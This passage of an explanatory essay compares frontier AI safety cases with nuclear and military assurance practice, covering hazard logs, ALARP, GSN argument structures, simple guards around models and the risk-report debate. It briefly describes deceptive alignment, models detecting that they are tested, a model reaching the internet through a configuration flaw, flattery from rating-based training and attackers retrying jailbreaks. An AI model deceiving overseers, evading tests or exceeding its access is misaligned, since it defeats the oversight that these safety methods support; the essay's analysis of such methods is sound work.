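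They also object to splitting the work into separate documents, such as a "pretraining safety case", though not all assurance specialists agree. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes component safety cases inside an overarching one as typical, and British nuclear operators write a new version of the safety case for each stage of a plant's life. Splitting is risky mainly when nobody is responsible for the whole argument. The training team may then rely on monitoring to catch a problem that the monitoring team assumes training has removed.

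The narrow version of safety cases used in AI may already be confusing people about how older industries use them. In a 2025 paper on how AI companies should report safety tests, Bowen and three colleagues took British military rules to mean that "testing can stop" after one compelling safety case. Feakins and colleagues call this a straw man, because the Ministry of Defence expects reassessment until a system leaves service. They suspect that AI safety cases may have caused the misreading.

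### Starting from hazards

Safety engineers normally begin by listing hazards, or possible sources of harm. They try to eliminate each one, then reduce the likelihood or severity of any that remain. They record the residual risk, and a named owner decides whether to accept it. The safety argument comes after this work and is based on it.

AI safety cases usually start from capabilities and very large harms. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal is a hazard from the beginning, or only once someone can foresee enough deaths. A nuclear engineer would record the hazard immediately and then work out how much harm it could do. A developer who waits for the threshold may miss a fault while it is still easy to fix.

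The cyber template contains some hazard analysis, in its list of attackers, methods and targets, but it leaves the list of other dangers to whoever writes a full safety case.

Feakins and colleagues show what the missing record might look like for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The model learned about such weapons from its training data, which is too large to clean completely. The developer therefore uses people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse harmful requests. Some will still succeed, so the developer also trains the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. Training on people's ratings can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and someone has to accept that side effect explicitly.

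Companies already have much of the information needed for a hazard log in their test results and in the system cards they publish with new models. A log would put it in one place and give each unresolved problem an owner. This is probably the easiest technique to borrow, because it requires no new science. A log that people read would also have made the open hazards in the Nimrod project harder to overlook.

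### Requirements without standards

In older industries, standards help engineers turn a general duty into a specific requirement. Suppose a boiler would overheat once in ten years without protection, and its owner can tolerate this once in 10,000 years. The automatic cut-out may then fail no more than once in 1,000 times it is needed. Standards group such requirements into Safety Integrity Levels, and carmakers have their own version in ISO 26262.

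Feakins and colleagues see a possible equivalent of integrity levels in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. A company uses a capability level to decide when it needs stronger safeguards, but the level doesn't specify how often those safeguards may fail, as an integrity level does for the boiler's cut-out. To calculate an acceptable failure rate for jailbreaks, a developer would need to know how often people will attempt serious harm and how much harm is tolerable, and nobody has agreed on either number. Some safety engineers have also doubted the value of integrity levels for software since at least 2001.

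Feakins and colleagues are less consistent about standards than about hazards. Clymer and colleagues suggest that good safety-case arguments could become fixed standards, and Feakins and colleagues object because they think safety cases should stay flexible. Yet they also want industry standards for AI hazards, and British nuclear operators settle most design decisions by following established good practice. The two positions are compatible if a company that meets a standard still has to argue that the standard is enough for its own model.

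### ALARP and unlimited harm

ALARP, the duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, works for a £5 million generator. But Feakins and colleagues point out that if an AI system had even a negligible chance of destroying humanity, the severity of the harm "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases the problem, because the owner may still go ahead when further safety measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

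Treating ALARP as a calculation makes the problem worse. If a harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no safeguard is too expensive. The developer would have to buy every safeguard and still not release the model, because withholding it would reduce the risk further.

A finite figure doesn't help much. At the £2 million per death in the invented nuclear example, eight billion deaths would cost £16,000 trillion. If a safeguard cuts the chance of extinction by one in a billion, its expected benefit is

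£16,000 trillion × 0.000000001 = £16 million.

If it cuts the chance by one in a million, the benefit is £16 billion. A company can't find out by experiment which of these is closer to the truth, so the calculation could justify almost any decision.

ALARP can still work as a qualitative duty, which is how ONR mainly uses it. A developer could be required to adopt every safeguard that a competent competitor uses, and to explain in words why it rejected anything stronger. But nuclear operators also face an upper limit of tolerable risk, above which a new plant should not run. Without such a limit, ALARP would let the company that wants to release a model decide the most important question, which is whether the model is too dangerous to release.

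### The case the critics built

Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases written in GSN. The two hazardous events they work through are harmful output about CBRN weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing its own.

- Goal: the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context
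  - Strategy: argue about each event on a list of hazardous events
    - Goal: the risk of deceptive alignment is sufficiently controlled
      - Goals: there are sufficient controls during development, at deployment and after deployment
    - Goal: hazardous CBRN output is sufficiently controlled
      - Goals: the same three

Evidence then supports each of the lower goals. For weapons, the developer could show that it filtered the training data, checked who its users were and monitored the model's output. For deceptive alignment, it could show that training made the model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully how it reaches its answers, and that researchers examining its internal workings rarely found signs that it had detected that it was being tested.

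This structure has an advantage over the cyber template because it doesn't depend on the model being weak, so it wouldn't fail when a new model outperformed the apprentices. It also requires the developer to account for its training decisions.

But the hardest parts are still blank. The evidence boxes contain entries such as an "X%" fall in harmful answers or more than X hours of red teaming before a jailbreak, and the diagram doesn't specify how large X must be. "Sufficiently controlled" therefore has no defined threshold, like "unacceptable risk" in the cyber template. A marker shows that the case needs confidence that the list of hazardous events is complete, but the diagram gives no grounds for that confidence. Whoever writes the safety case must also choose between two published definitions of deceptive alignment, and evidence that suits one may not suit the other.

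Much of the proposed evidence comes from the same alignment research whose safety cases the critics consider inadequate. It includes training through debate, which its own proponents consider too weak to support a safety case with current techniques. Safety engineers can improve the structure of such an argument, but nobody has the experimental results it needs.

AISI and its co-authors had already conceded several of these points before the York paper appeared. Goemans and colleagues called their template a proof of concept, and AISI's researchers published their own list of open problems. In a 2024 post, AISI wrote that frontier AI was more uncertain than other industries with safety cases because it lacked "established theory and practice". AISI also said it was talking to system safety researchers. The post doesn't mention ALARP, and the template leaves the acceptable level of risk for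 someone else to decide.

A nuclear operator writes about an actual plant, whereas neither the York case nor AISI's published sketches describe a real model. That difference may matter a good deal. Sam Bowman's team had worked on misalignment safety cases for more than two years, including detailed exercises for hypothetical models. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by FAR.AI, he says that working on a current model dramatically changed the team's focus, because they had to establish what security and interpretability evidence they actually had.

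### Trusting the guard instead of the model

Bloomfield and Rushby take a different lesson from older industries in *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Engineers traditionally trust a critical component only if they understand nearly everything it can do, which isn't feasible for a large AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the model, which may itself be the hazard, as little as possible and use defence in depth, surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can understand and test.

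OpenAI's Control Room is a guard of this kind, because it can stop a model's output without relying on an understanding of what the model is doing. Simple guards can still fail. At OpenAI, a configuration flaw let a model reach the internet. But engineers could find and fix that flaw, which is much harder to do with a flaw in what a model has learned.

A simple guard can block an internet address, but it can't check a thousand lines of code for an attack. That requires another AI model, which the developer must then argue is trustworthy too. The approach therefore suits models that work in closed settings better than chatbots that anyone can ask anything.

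Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue for a broader kind of safety case in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The safety case should weigh safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, join the technical and social sides of the argument, and build on established safety practice. It should also cover the whole system in which people use a model. A hospital, for example, could not rely on the model developer's safety case alone, because the developer doesn't know how doctors will use the model's answers when they are tired.

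A developer could use both Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, which requires less knowledge of the model, and the BIG argument, which requires more knowledge of the model's surroundings. But the BIG argument would make the safety case much longer, and older industries already struggle to keep theirs short enough for anyone to read.

### The opposite criticism

In his 2025 post *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that companies should put less emphasis on safety cases, even well-written ones. The post is notable partly because Redwood helped AISI write its control sketch.

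He worries that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will think less clearly about whether it is. The pressure is worse because he expects that a company unable to make a good safety case would very likely go ahead anyway, and would want the document to make it look as good as possible. Leveson made a similar point about confirmation bias, but the engineers she criticised faced a regulator who could reject their safety cases.

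Some arithmetic shows why the power to refuse matters. Suppose that a company would publish a safety case for 95% of its safe models and 90% of its dangerous ones. The existence of a safety case then says almost nothing about the model, since the ratio of the two figures is only about 1.06. Now suppose that an independent reviewer rejects 10% of the cases for safe models and 80% of those for dangerous ones, and that the company can't proceed without approval. The ratio becomes

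(0.95 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2) = 4.75,

so an approved safety case is real evidence. A reader of *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* commented on a forum that the comparison changes if someone actually evaluates safety cases and can stop the research.

Greenblatt would have companies publish a risk report instead. It would set out the strongest evidence for and against serious risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff, and dangers that the company can't rule out. It wouldn't need to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts without a financial interest would check the report and any cuts the company made for publication. Ideally, they would write it themselves, with the same access as employees.

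Greenblatt also discusses the best objection to his proposal, which is that evidence will be scarce and companies can avoid looking for it. When evidence is scarce, a developer has to stop if it must prove safety, but can go ahead if critics must prove danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs on developers, but doubts that a badly argued safety case will lead the public to demand action. He would let a company include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it, and would want the company to say when it can no longer argue convincingly for safety.

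Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt has described a bad safety case. They say a good one gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so his complaint supports theirs. This only partly answers him, because better hazard analysis would make the evidence more balanced but wouldn't stop a company from going ahead with a weak case. A traditional safety case works best when somebody can overrule the company. Greenblatt's proposal fits companies that nobody can overrule. Until that changes, a risk report with a safety case inside it is probably safer, because readers could compare the argument with the evidence it leaves out.

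### How far the analogy holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons and treaties. Critics of the analogy object that AI has far more uses than a bomb, is harder to detect and develops faster and less predictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can still supply useful concepts and warnings, and that we can learn even from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But she accepts that transferring a policy directly requires much closer similarity. That requirement applies to safety cases because they are a direct transfer.

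The comparison with nuclear power and aviation holds fairly well for institutions. Buhl and colleagues list the conditions under which a regulator should prefer safety cases to fixed rules. Among others, these are that good rules are hard to write, that companies know more than the regulator, and that there are few companies, all able to afford the work. Buhl and colleagues thought these conditions were likely to hold for frontier AI, and the same conditions fit nuclear power well. They were less sure that frontier AI met a further condition, that the risk be high enough, because experts disagreed about it.

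The comparison is much weaker on evidence. In one example, Buhl and colleagues define a risk as unacceptable if an event that kills at least 1,000 people has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million or more. A nuclear engineer can work towards such a figure from the failure rates of pumps and generators, but an AI developer has no comparable set of parts to work from. Because copies of a model come from the same training, they also tend to fail together, like two generators in the same flooded building.

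Developers also lack anything like the known physics of a reactor. Lee and colleagues observe that traditional safety cases assume a precise specification and well-understood components, while developers discover what a model can do after training it. Many AI evaluations therefore test whether a model is any worse than an existing system. Aviation regulators similarly derived the one-in-a-billion limit from the existing accident rate, but they had measured that rate, whereas the people or software a model is compared with may never have been formally certified.

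Intelligent adversaries are a bigger difference. An attacker would wait until the backup generator is out for repair, while a flood would coincide with the repair only by chance. If a safeguard fails on one prompt in 1,000, an ordinary user will rarely notice, but an attacker can keep trying until a prompt gets through and then share it. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases apart from security cases, and they criticise AI researchers for blurring the two. But an argument about misuse has to account for attackers, which weakens the critics' claim that established safety techniques transfer directly.

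A nuclear safety case also covers one plant with one purpose. Buhl and colleagues accept that the "operational context" of an AI model may be a service that almost anyone can use for almost anything, so limiting the claim to one setting rules out very little. Their example does limit the claim in time, allowing for a year of better prompts and software, and for extra training that uses about a tenth of the original computing power, after which the developer must write a new case. Given how much a larger budget alone changed AISI's results in 2026, a developer could use up that margin well before the year was over.

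### What carried over

The documents and notations transferred easily because a company can adopt them on its own. Independent enforcement and agreed limits did not, because they need a regulator, a law or an industry agreement. The measurements are missing for a different reason, which is that no institution can produce them just by requiring them.

| Element of the older practice | Status | What has happened to it in frontier AI |
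|---|---|---|
| Definition of a safety case | Intact | AISI adopted the Ministry of Defence's wording |
| CAE and GSN notations | Intact | Researchers use both, sometimes leaving out steps in the argument |
| Side-claims and defeaters | Intact | The cyber template includes both, and Barrett and colleagues extended the search for defeaters |
| Hazard analysis | Altered | It usually starts from dangerous capabilities and catastrophic harm |
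| Defence in depth | Altered | Developers combine refusals, classifiers, monitoring and bans, which one jailbreak may defeat together |
| Through-life safety case | Altered | Most published examples cover release; OpenAI has added training and internal use |
| Periodic review | Altered | Researchers propose live indicators, because ten years is far too long |
| Independent review | Altered | Outsiders examine selected claims on terms that companies agree to |
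| Duty-holder | Altered | The company takes responsibility for safety, but no regulator enforces a duty to justify it |
| ALARP | Missing | No developer has a legal duty to reduce risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Numerical limits on risk | Missing | Researchers give examples, but no regulator or industry body has set a limit |
| Standards for deriving requirements | Missing | AISI and the leading companies have only begun to work on them |
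| Measured failure rates | Missing | Test scores don't show how often a model will cause serious harm |
| A regulator's approval before operation | Missing | Governments have delayed some models, but none has to accept a safety case first |
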